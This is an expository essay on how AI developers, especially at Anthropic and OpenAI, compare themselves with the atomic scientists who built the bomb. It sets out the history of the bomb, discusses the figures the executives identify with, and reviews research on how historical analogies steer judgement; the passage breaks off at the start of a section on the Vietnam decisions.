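# The atomic bomb as a historical analogy in AI safety culture

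## The history of the bomb that AI developers cite

Many people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or work on its safety look to the history of the atomic bomb, and the physicists who made it, to understand their own position. The employee book club at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, ordered 100 copies of Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a 900-page history from 1986, and in late 2025 Rhodes travelled to San Francisco to speak to the club. The Information's *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts the book among his favourites and has said that he identifies with Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and later campaigned to keep it under control. Rhodes himself made a less dramatic comparison, to earlier alarms over new technologies such as the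 preaching against coal in 17th-century Britain, and he expects society to tame AI slowly with laws and customs.

In an analogy, people apply conclusions from a familiar case, the source, to a new one, the target. Here the bomb is the source and AI is the target. A disanalogy is a difference between the two that weakens such a conclusion. Most people in AI who make the comparison work at or near frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. They expect, or at least take seriously, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many of them think it would bring an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that experts and government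 officials outside the companies also regularly compare superintelligence with the first nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's employees read about the bomb, and the comparison may affect the company's safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger in practice. Their reading is not evidence that the comparison holds or that it has changed a decision. Any effect would depend largely on which part of the history they have in mind, because different episodes suggest different lessons.

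### The chain reaction and fission, 1933–1939

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had made his career in Berlin, left Germany on an empty train to Vienna around 1 April 1933, two months after Hitler came to power. He recalled in his *Reminiscences* that the same train was overcrowded a day later, and that the Nazis stopped it at the frontier and interrogated the passengers. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he was already worrying that year about the weapons the Nazis might make from nuclear physics.

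In September, in London, Leo Szilard read in *The Times* that Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, had dismissed any practical use of atomic energy. Istvan Hargittai's *Leo Szilard* (2023) describes him thinking about the article as he walked along Southampton Row. While crossing a street, he thought of the chain reaction. He already knew H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which features atomic bombs, and the Nuclear Museum traces his fascination with atomic energy to it.

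The idea rests on the neutron, a particle that physicists had discovered the year before. It has no electric charge, so an atom's nucleus does not repel it. If the nucleus of some element breaks up when a neutron hits it and releases two neutrons, those two can break up two more nuclei and release four, and so on. After 80 doublings, the reaction has split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, the 80 doublings take about a millionth of a second.

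Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and asked the British authorities to keep it secret. He did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and his worked examples used beryllium, carbon and particles whose existence nobody had demonstrated. The Nuclear Museum, citing the historian Alex Wellerstein, notes that parts of the patent were wrong. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, goes too far in describing it as a patent for the atomic bomb that made Szilard the bomb's legal inventor. A physicist in 1934 could reasonably have ignored it. Szilard did gain a head start of about five years in thinking through what a chain reaction would mean.

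Uranium turned out to be the element Szilard needed for a chain reaction. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner, Hahn's long-time collaborator, had fled to Sweden that summer. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and they named the process fission. Each split releases tens of millions of times as much energy as an atom yields in a chemical explosion. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took the news to the United States in January 1939. By March, Szilard and others had found that fission also releases the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Szilard was already urging colleagues not to publish such results.

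The difficulty of obtaining usable uranium reassured Bohr. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which is fissile, meaning that its nuclei split readily enough to keep a chain reaction going. The two are very hard to separate because they are chemically almost identical. The Hungarian physicist Edward Teller later recalled Bohr saying that nobody could separate them without turning the whole country into a factory. The other important fissile material is plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. A bomb needs a minimum quantity of uranium-235 or plutonium, called the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller lump.

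### From the Einstein letter to Nagasaki, 1939–1945

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had largely drafted. Einstein warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had seized. He asked for regular contact between the government and the physicists, and for a secure supply of ore. The immediate result was a small committee and 6,000 dollars for experiments, though popular accounts treat the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project. A stronger push came from Britain. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees, calculated in March 1940 that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, not tons. A British committee confirmed that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped to persuade Washington in 1941. The US Army took charge the following year.

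The Manhattan Project, a secret American-led programme with British and Canadian participation, employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about 2 billion dollars. Most of the money went on making fissile material at huge plants in Tennessee and Washington State, roughly as Bohr had predicted. About 4 per cent went to the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the theoretical physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bomb. In Chicago, Szilard worked on the first reactor, which sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The Nuclear Museum credits him with the arrangement of the uranium inside it and with helping to trace an impurity in the graphite that would have spoiled the experiment.

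By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence officers had learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project continued, now with Japan as the target. Its physicists had already concluded that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. On 16 July the project exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert, in a test Oppenheimer named Trinity. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the number killed by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

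The speed of the bomb's development still impresses people in AI. According to Forbes India's *Sam Altman*, the OpenAI chief executive showed a reporter a rod of depleted uranium from his collection of historic objects and marvelled that physicists had gone from theory to a bomb in "a couple of decades". Physicists had a bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

### The scientists did not agree

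The atomic scientists were the physicists and chemists who discovered fission, built the first bombs or campaigned over their control. Documents from the summer of 1945 show that they disagreed about using the bomb even before Hiroshima. In June, Oppenheimer and three other senior physicists advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, but added that their colleagues' opinions were "not unanimous". These documents do not support the common story that the scientists built the bomb out of fear of Hitler and all turned against it after Hiroshima.

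In a July poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, 15 per cent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would bring a prompt surrender with the fewest American deaths. Another 46 per cent preferred a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a fresh chance to surrender before full use, and 26 per cent preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers present. The remaining 13 per cent opposed any military use in that war. The most popular answer is ambiguous, since a "military demonstration" could mean a blast over an empty bay or over a town. Chicago was the centre of opposition within the project, so doubts were probably less common at its other sites.

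Szilard had done as much as anyone to get the work started. He had wanted a bomb as protection against a German one, and he thought that reason had gone once Germany was beaten. In July 1945 he petitioned the president, one of the efforts to curb the bomb's use that his biographer William Lanouette discussed in a 2014 interview with the Nuclear Museum. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had resigned his chair at Göttingen in protest against the Nazis, led a group in Chicago that asked for a demonstration before the bomb was used in an attack. Franck's main worry was that a surprise attack would wreck the chances of a later agreement to control the weapon. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, had already left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, and he later spent half a century working for disarmament.

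Bohr had raised the question of control earlier. After escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, he joined the project as an adviser, but his chief concern was the arms race he expected after the war. In 1944 he tried to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it. They refused, and agreed that someone should watch Bohr for leaks. From 1942 onwards, Teller was more interested in the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. When Szilard asked him to support the petition, Teller replied that scientists had no special claim to decide how the bomb was used just because they had worked out how to make it.

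Oppenheimer is the hardest of them to classify. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* acknowledges that his best-known line about Trinity, "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds", comes from a 1965 television documentary, in which he said he had thought it twenty years earlier. By the autumn of 1945 he was calling the bomb "an evil thing". Yet in a recently released interview from 1960 he described making it as his duty. His grandson Charles Oppenheimer observed, at a discussion reported by the American Institute of Physics, that he "did not apologize". Kai Bird, who co-wrote the standard biography, was puzzled by the remarks and wondered what documents Oppenheimer had seen by then. He may have felt both remorse and a sense of duty.

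Later justifications tend to obscure what participants thought at the time. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Michael Nielsen (2023) told an audience that included many AI workers that people now defend the project by saying that it saved lives by ending the war, that nuclear deterrence seems to have worked, or that the bomb was inevitable. He argued that such reasons played little or no part for most participants at the start. This fits the early record, where the main motive was fear of a German bomb, at least among the refugees.

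### Control, the hydrogen bomb and the treaties, 1946–1970

After the war, Oppenheimer helped draft an American plan for international control, which means giving an international body the power to inspect or own a dangerous technology. The United States presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, but Soviet opposition had effectively killed it by the end of the year. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected and with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

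Within weeks American scientists were arguing over how to respond. Teller pressed for an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to force light nuclei together and has no obvious upper limit on its power. Oppenheimer chaired the advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb from the Army. In October 1949 the committee advised against such an effort, and he and five colleagues warned that the hydrogen bomb might become a weapon of genocide. This was a moral stand, as Nautilus presents it, but the members also doubted that the existing design would work and favoured building more fission weapons. President Truman rejected their advice in January 1950. A year later Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that did work. Oppenheimer, who later called it "technically sweet", largely dropped his resistance.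 The first full test, in November 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Oppenheimer's earlier opposition was one of the charges at his security hearing in 1954, along with his pre-war links with communists. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. Physics Today's *Snapshots of Oppenheimer* recounts that the commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance while he was at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The revocation ended his career as a government adviser. Scientific societies had to decide how to respond, which is the subject of Allison Buser's 2026 article in Physics Today. The US government annulled the revocation in 2022 because it found that the process had been unfair.

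International rules on nuclear weapons came late and were incomplete. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in March 1970, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate disarmament. All other members gave up the right to acquire them and accepted the agency's inspections in return for access to civilian technology. The inspectors mainly track fissile material, which remains the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons.

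## How AI developers came to compare themselves with the atomic scientists

People worried about AI were drawing on the history of the bomb well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would let small groups cause enormous destruction, and he retold the story of Oppenheimer and Los Alamos as a warning about scientists who get carried along by their own work. Joy concluded that researchers should give up the most dangerous lines of research, whereas the founders of the AI companies later drew on the same history and went ahead with building AI.

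### AI risk researchers and the founding of OpenAI

The first specialists in AI risk were at least as interested in the nuclear physics as in the physicists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the first reactor as a model in a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and his team had built the reactor in Chicago by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Until the pile was nearly complete, each generation of neutrons was smaller than the one before, so any reaction died away. The last layer made each generation about 1.0006 times as large as the previous one, and the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design might cross a similar threshold. He also warned against using the pace of AI research to judge how fast such an AI would improve, since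 the physicists had taken years to build a reactor in which the reaction then multiplied within minutes.

Others in this small field preferred Szilard's story, as an example of foresight. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has often told audiences how Szilard thought of the chain reaction within a day or so of Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy. He tells the story in response to colleagues who feel sure that human-level AI is far away. In 2015 Katja Grace wrote a case study of Szilard for Yudkowsky's institute, because Szilard had tried to reduce the danger of atomic weapons years before anyone could build one.

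On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so he thought someone other than Google should develop it first. He hoped to recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would earn start-up-style pay if the work succeeded, and the project would support regulation. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. They and others announced OpenAI that December. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

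This plan had little in common with the real Manhattan Project. The US Army ran the original in secret and the government owned the results, whereas Altman proposed a private organisation whose technology would belong to everyone. He kept the idea of gathering the best scientists in one place for an urgent and very ambitious job, which is what many people mean by "a Manhattan Project". He justified the plan with a version of the race argument, that one should build a dangerous technology before a worse or less careful rival does, which he could have made without mentioning the bomb.

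### Rhodes's book at Anthropic

In 2023 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent several weeks at Anthropic, which then had 160 employees. Roose (2023) reported in *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* that some of them compared themselves to modern-day Robert Oppenheimers, and that Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* was popular there. One employee said he often lost sleep worrying about AI. Another estimated a 20 per cent chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within ten years. In The Atlantic the same month, Charlie Warzel described Rhodes's book as close to scripture for AI researchers who think their work might kill everyone. The book club placed its bulk order later, so interest in the book outlasted that summer's publicity.

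It is easy to see why such readers like the book. Rhodes opens with Szilard on the kerb in Southampton Row and takes hundreds of pages to reach the Manhattan Project. Much of that space follows a few dozen physicists who know one another, argue by letter and meet in Copenhagen, Göttingen or Cambridge. Many did their best work in their twenties or thirties, and Oppenheimer was 38 when the Army chose him to direct Los Alamos. A researcher at a young company, with clever friends who expect to change the world, will find this familiar. Physicists were only a small part of the project, though, and few AI researchers seem to compare themselves with its other workers, such as the people who operated the plants in Tennessee.

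Rhodes also describes a discovery that nobody could undo. Once Hahn and Strassmann's result was known, physicists in several countries confirmed fission within weeks, and one laboratory's decision to stop would not have changed how uranium behaves. Readers at Anthropic had an obvious counterpart in scaling laws, the mathematical relationships that predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. Several of the company's founders had worked on them. According to Roose, they had seen at OpenAI that a model became more capable without any major change to its design, and they worried that companies would keep enlarging their models until they became dangerous. Amodei recalled in 2026 that few people had believed this at first, and in Rhodes's account few believed Szilard at first either.

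The parallel fits the discovery well but fits what came after it less well. Nobody could have changed the fact that fission is possible, but the bomb still took a huge industrial effort and a president's decision. Frontier models likewise depend on expensive hardware and on companies that choose to train them. A reader can accept that scaling laws are permanent and still think that people have a choice about the next model.

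Bohr is the conscience of the book. Rhodes gives much space to his belief that the bomb was an opportunity as well as a danger, because no country alone could defend itself against such weapons and governments might therefore finally accept openness and common control. Bohr later said of his time in America that "they didn't need my help in making the atom bomb". His example is attractive to someone inside an AI company who cares most about what the technology will lead to, but Bohr's presence at Los Alamos gave him no influence over the decision he cared about most.

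Haydn Belfield, then a researcher on existential risk at the University of Cambridge, helped to explain the appeal of such figures to people worried about AI in a 2022 essay, *Are You Really in a Race?* He presented Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear-war planner who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, as much like his readers. Both were clever and morally serious, saw a danger before most others, and were close enough to power to act on it. Belfield meant the comparison as a warning, because each man had wrongly believed that his side was in a close race. On this account, readers who recognise themselves in Szilard should be more suspicious of their own certainty.

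### The film

Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* opened on 21 July 2023 and brought the comparison to a much larger public. Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had already invoked Oppenheimer in newspaper interviews that spring, and Roose's article had appeared ten days before the release. At a preview discussion in July, Nolan said that leading AI researchers had told him they were living through their own "Oppenheimer moment". The phrase has since become common in headlines.

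Altman wrote on Twitter that he had hoped *Oppenheimer* would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but that it had missed the mark. This was an odd hope for a film that spends much of its three hours on remorse and the 1954 security hearing, but it fits his earlier email, in which the Manhattan Project stood for ambition.

Others in the industry used the film to think about responsibility. Nielsen gave his 2023 talk before a private screening. An organiser invited him because he had worked both on AI and, in 1997 and 1998, at Los Alamos. He told the audience that people who build AI while fearing its effects are in a similar position to the Manhattan Project's participants. He said he was uncomfortable with the invitation because he was not yet confident about which choices to recommend.

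The film was still a reference point almost three years later. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, began with the scene in which Oppenheimer tells President Truman that he has blood on his hands. Truman answers that the people of Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. The real Oppenheimer said something similar to Truman in October 1945, but accounts of the reply differ, and Truman embellished his own over the years. If the film's Truman is right, responsibility lies with the politicians who use a technology, which is a convenient view for those who build or finance it.

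Leo Szilard appears only briefly in the film *Oppenheimer*, but Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* introduces him on its first page. An AI executive who identifies with Szilard therefore probably learned about him from reading.

### Which scientist they choose

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that the few hundred people who understood where AI was heading might go down in history like "Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller". The comparison is useless as a guide to how AI developers should behave, because the three men disagreed about using the bomb.

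Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, drew on Oppenheimer's words to explain why he continued his work. At a meeting in London in 2015, Hinton predicted that political systems would use AI to terrorise people, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he was doing the research. Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Raffi Khatchadourian, who reported the exchange in The New Yorker, thought the phrase echoed Oppenheimer. In May 2023, just after leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, Hinton told The New York Times that he used to answer such questions by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. The newspaper reported that he no longer said this.

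Oppenheimer said at his security hearing that scientists argue about what to do with a technology only after they have had their technical success, and that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. He was answering hostile questions and describing how scientists behave, so it is hard to read the remark as advice. Hinton seems to have used it in the same spirit, as an admission. His own career followed the pattern fairly closely, as he argued about the technology in public only after he had succeeded with it.

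Altman has usually invoked Oppenheimer to stress ambition or inevitability. In a March 2023 profile, Cade Metz of The New York Times recalled a 2019 dinner at which Altman called the Manhattan Project an effort "on the scale of OpenAI" and pointed out that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. Altman also paraphrased Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible." He was probably adapting Oppenheimer's statement that the deep things in science are found because it was possible to find them. Oppenheimer was talking about discoveries, but Altman's version extends the claim to technology, including products that a company decides to make, and so relieves the people who make them of much of the responsibility.

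By October 2026 Altman was playing down the role of individuals. When Mark Guiducci, the editor of Vanity Fair, raised Oppenheimer in an interview, Altman said he did not want to show "false modesty" but called the invention of AI "a collective effort". He went on to describe "a relatively small number of brilliant scientists and engineers" who had done something amazing. Readers take a similar picture from the first half of Rhodes's book. A columnist in Mint quoted Altman's answer and rejected the comparison, objecting that Altman is a businessman and a judge of talent, whereas Oppenheimer was a scientist. The objection is reasonable for Altman but would not apply to Hinton or to Amodei, who trained as a physicist.

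Altman was more comfortable being compared to Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire from the gods for humanity. Yildirim (2026), in *Sam Altman Thinks He's the Prometheus of Silicon Valley*, reported that in the same interview Altman compared AI to fire or electricity and hoped people would remember OpenAI for giving it to everyone. When Guiducci suggested that this was Prometheus, Altman agreed that it was "closer to that than other things you could come up with". The two comparisons are closer than they look, since Nolan based his film on a biography of Oppenheimer titled *American Prometheus*, but they suggest different policies. Someone who thinks of AI as fire will want it shared as widely as possible and see restrictions on access mainly as a loss, whereas hardly anyone after 1945 wanted atomic bombs to be widely available.

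In June 2026, Amodei told Emily Chang in a Bloomberg interview, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), that he identified with Szilard and not with Oppenheimer. The published summary of the interview gives no explicit reason. The closest it comes is his emphasis on the need for checks and balances in AI development, which fits Szilard's later campaigning. In a longer version, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Chang asked him directly whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer. Within a minute they were discussing his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of civilisational collapse, a risk he argued Anthropic lowers more than it raises.

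Szilard is a flattering but imperfect choice. He never ran a laboratory, and he had so little authority that General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, tried in 1942 to have him interned. He petitioned because he could not make the decisions himself, as Amodei can. By his own account in the longer interview, Amodei had kept a model called Mythos from public release because of the risk of cyberattacks, at a commercial cost, and had cut off customers in China at a cost of several hundred million dollars. He had also refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Szilard would probably have approved of some of this, but these are a director's decisions, and in that respect Amodei's job is much more like Oppenheimer's, or even Groves's.

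Szilard's earlier push for a bomb is a closer parallel to Amodei's position. Amodei told Chang that he does not believe in shutting the technology down and that the task is to mitigate the risks. A critic of Anthropic could therefore accept the comparison and point out that Szilard got the bomb project started but failed to stop the bomb's use.

Critics have made their own comparisons. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* likens AI's builders to Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, who calculated in 1960 that a nuclear war might kill 160 million Americans and argued that most survivors could still lead normal and happy lives. Kahn discussed enormous losses calmly, and an AI company employee who predicts a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe over lunch invites the comparison. But Kahn wanted Americans to fear nuclear war less, while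 people who quote such numbers about AI usually want the public to be more afraid.

All of these comparisons draw attention to character. The New Republic's *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?* argues that AI companies gain when the public debates whether their chief executives are good people, because the executives have a financial interest in the outcome whatever their character. The article discusses Altman's interviews in general, but its point applies fairly strongly to the Oppenheimer question. An interviewer who asks which physicist an executive resembles leaves out the question of who can overrule that executive. A related charge is that the comparison flatters those who make it.

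### Nielsen's four responses

Nielsen made comparisons with individual atomic scientists more useful by asking what each did when his reasons for working on the bomb came into question. He described four responses and called them caricatures, historically incomplete but useful for thinking.

Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, passed the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Nielsen believes that both were trying to do right but made a terrible error of judgement, and he concludes that caring, courage and imagination are not enough. An AI researcher who followed them would send a rival government the company's methods or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), believing that no country should have them alone. Such a leak could do more than theirs did, because the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium after Fuchs had described the bomb,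 whereas anyone who copies the weights has the model. The example of Fuchs and Hall is not a reason to avoid telling a regulator or a journalist that a company has hidden a safety problem, which is a different act.

Robert Wilson joined the Manhattan Project on principle, after thinking hard about what German physics and industry could do. He half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered, but stayed until the bombings of Japan and later regretted it. After the Trinity test, he told an exuberant Richard Feynman, whom he had recruited, that they had made a terrible thing. A worried researcher could cite Wilson's example to justify joining an AI company for a definite reason, on condition that they leave or reconsider when the reason no longer applies. But Wilson stayed even though his reason had an unmistakable end date, and competition between AI companies will not end with a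 surrender. A researcher who takes Wilson seriously would have to write down in advance what would make them leave, and perhaps give the note to a friend.

Nielsen thinks Oppenheimer acted partly from real fear of the Nazis and partly from ambition. Oppenheimer later said that a scientist has to do such work and that the problem was too sweet to leave alone, and Nielsen sees a good deal of self-justification in these statements. Oppenheimer's response is the most permissive of the four. It would allow a researcher to build any model that is interesting and possible and discuss the consequences later, which is presumably why Hinton stopped quoting the line about sweetness.

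Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb. The head of security at Los Alamos threatened him and falsely accused him of meeting Soviet agents, and leaving meant turning his back on his most important colleagues. He did not expect his departure to affect the project, and it didn't. Nielsen is most interested in the later effects of Rotblat's private decision. It eventually led to the Pugwash Conferences, meetings of scientists on arms control that both Robert McNamara, the former US defence secretary, and Mikhail Gorbachev credited with helping to reduce the nuclear danger. Rotblat won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Nielsen concludes that people are wrong to justify taking part on the grounds that one person's refusal changes nothing.

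His argument relies on one exceptional case, Joseph Rotblat's. Lise Meitner and Franco Rasetti, a close colleague of Fermi's, refused to work on the bomb, but neither refusal led to anything like Pugwash. Rotblat's example shows that leaving can matter in ways nobody foresees, but not that it usually does. Worried AI researchers, several of whom have resigned, can still take it as permission to leave without first proving that their resignation will work.

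The four do not include Szilard, Bohr or Teller. Leaving out Szilard makes the scheme awkward to apply to Amodei, because Szilard stayed with the project and campaigned from inside it. His position is probably the most common one among worried people at AI companies, and it can excuse a great deal if they don't actually campaign.

Nielsen also met someone who fitted none of these models, a senior person at a well-known AI start-up who told him at a party that humanity had about a 50 per cent chance of extinction from AI. When Nielsen asked why, in that case, they worked there, the person replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Physicists at Los Alamos had modest pay and lived on muddy streets, so the history of the bomb does little to explain this motive.

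### How much the evidence can bear

Nearly everything known about these comparisons comes from interviews, reading habits and public remarks. Roose wrote that "some" Anthropic employees compared themselves to Oppenheimer, but he didn't say how many, and the company has grown enormously since his visit. There are more systematic studies of the field. AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about timelines and risks, and in 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues analysed the culture of the AI safety community through its forums, forecasts, research and prize competitions. Neither project was designed to count how many people in AI see themselves as atomic scientists, or to find out what they do differently as a result.

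The public remarks are also weaker evidence because journalists often supply the comparison. Guiducci brought up Oppenheimer with Altman, and Chang asked Amodei about him. A chief executive facing that question three years after a famous film has probably prepared an answer. Altman's 2015 email is better evidence because it was private and unprompted. Amodei's attachment to Szilard also seems sincere, given the book club and his known liking for Rhodes.

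There is much less evidence that the comparison changed a decision. When Roose asked Amodei in 2023 why Anthropic did not stop building such models, Amodei said that researchers need powerful models to study their dangers, that some of the discoveries that make models more dangerous also make them safer, and that if everyone of good conscience refused to take part, only people without scruples would be left. None of these reasons, as Roose reports them, refers to the bomb. Anthropic had also built a version of Claude in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but did not release it. Roose attributes that decision only to employees' fears of misuse, though some of them may well have been reading Rhodes at the time.

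## How historical analogies steer judgement

Book clubs and interviews show that people in AI think about the bomb, but not how much it affects their decisions. Psychologists and political scientists have studied the influence of historical analogies more directly. Most of their evidence is about wars, so it applies to AI only indirectly, though people presumably reason from analogies in much the same way in both fields.

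### The steps of an analogy

*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) divides reasoning by analogy into four steps. A person retrieves a source case from memory and matches its parts to parts of the target, the situation they are trying to understand. They then infer something new about the target from what happened in the source, and check that inference against the facts of the target, adapting or dropping it if it doesn't fit. Someone who remembers the Manhattan Project, matches AI researchers to its physicists and infers that the government will take over their work has completed three of the steps, but still has to check whether today's government has any such plan.

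The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that an analogy carries over the relations between things, not their individual attributes. In her standard example, comparing an atom to the solar system suggests that lighter electrons circle a heavier nucleus because it attracts them, but not that the nucleus is hot and yellow like the sun. She also proposed that people prefer relations that are connected to one another, especially by cause and effect. They therefore ignore that the sun is hotter than the planets, a relation that doesn't help explain the orbits.

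Much of the resemblance between AI and the bomb is superficial. In both cases, brilliant young people work on something secret, the sums of money are enormous, and Altman shares Oppenheimer's birthday. A shared relation would be, for example, that a group builds a dangerous technology because it fears that a rival will get it. Inferences about AI need relations of this kind, and the researchers' age and brilliance don't affect how good those inferences are.

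Surface likeness matters most when people search their memory for an analogy. Gentner's entry on analogy in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, whose participants had all seen certain popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*. They read about a new situation with the same underlying structure as one of the films and had to think of a persuasive analogy. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent used the film, compared with 30 per cent when it did not.

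AI researchers may therefore think of the bomb partly because laboratories and secrecy are conspicuous in both cases, and may overlook sources that look less similar but would teach them more. Surface likeness is still a reasonable guide, since things that look alike often work alike, and Gentner notes that experts become better at finding sources that share only relations. Few people in AI now have to think of the bomb analogy themselves, because Rhodes, Nolan and many journalists have already suggested it. Most errors therefore probably arise when people match the bomb to AI and check the comparison.

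### The bomb mapped onto AI

Matching the bomb to AI part by part gives mixed results.

| In the bomb's history | In AI | Inference that holds | Inference that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 and plutonium | Advanced chips | Few places can make them, so governments can restrict the supply | Inspectors can find them by their radiation |
| Uranium-235 and plutonium | Model weights | A thief who gets them avoids the most expensive part of the work | A theft leaves a gap in the stock |
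| Physicists | AI researchers | People close to the work may see a danger years before politicians do | They will have one employer, the government |
| US government | AI company | Whoever pays for the work has most of the say in how it proceeds | The owner will keep the technology to itself |
| Germany | Rival company or country | Fear of a rival can be a sincere reason to build | The rival must be far behind, because Germany was |

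Fissile material was the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, and anyone with enough of it was most of the way to having a bomb. In AI, these two roles are split between chips, which are the scarce input, and model weights, which are what a thief would want. The nuclear analogy suggests that whoever controls the scarce material controls who has the weapon, but this is only partly true of AI. A government that restricts chips can limit who trains the next powerful model, but it cannot recover a model whose weights are already on the internet. Anyone who runs a large model still needs some chips, however. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI and noted the same weakness in proposals to control AI through its hardware.

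The most doubtful match in the table is between the US government of 1942 and an AI company. An AI company could equally correspond to DuPont, the chemical firm that built and ran the plutonium plant in Washington State for a fee of one dollar above its costs. The government of 1942 would then correspond to today's government, and an AI company's chief executive should expect no say in how officials use the technology. DuPont could have declined the contract, but it had no influence over the choice of targets. Amodei has refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons, which counts against the comparison with DuPont, at least for now.

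Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. People can adapt concepts from nuclear strategy, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did when they turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In their version, each rival power is deterred from trying to dominate with superintelligence because the others could attack its AI infrastructure. People can also take warnings from failed nuclear policies, and the radical plans of the 1940s make it easier to discuss radical plans now.

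Hatz seems right about concepts and imagination, because a borrowed concept only has to describe AI well, whatever its origin. Warnings need more support. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the works Hatz reviewed, attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to Soviet suspicion that it would make American dominance permanent. That failure is a warning about AI only if a similar plan would arouse similar suspicion today. The link between the plan and the suspicion is a causal relation of Gentner's kind, so a warning needs as much checking as a recommendation does.

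### Analogies in the Vietnam decisions

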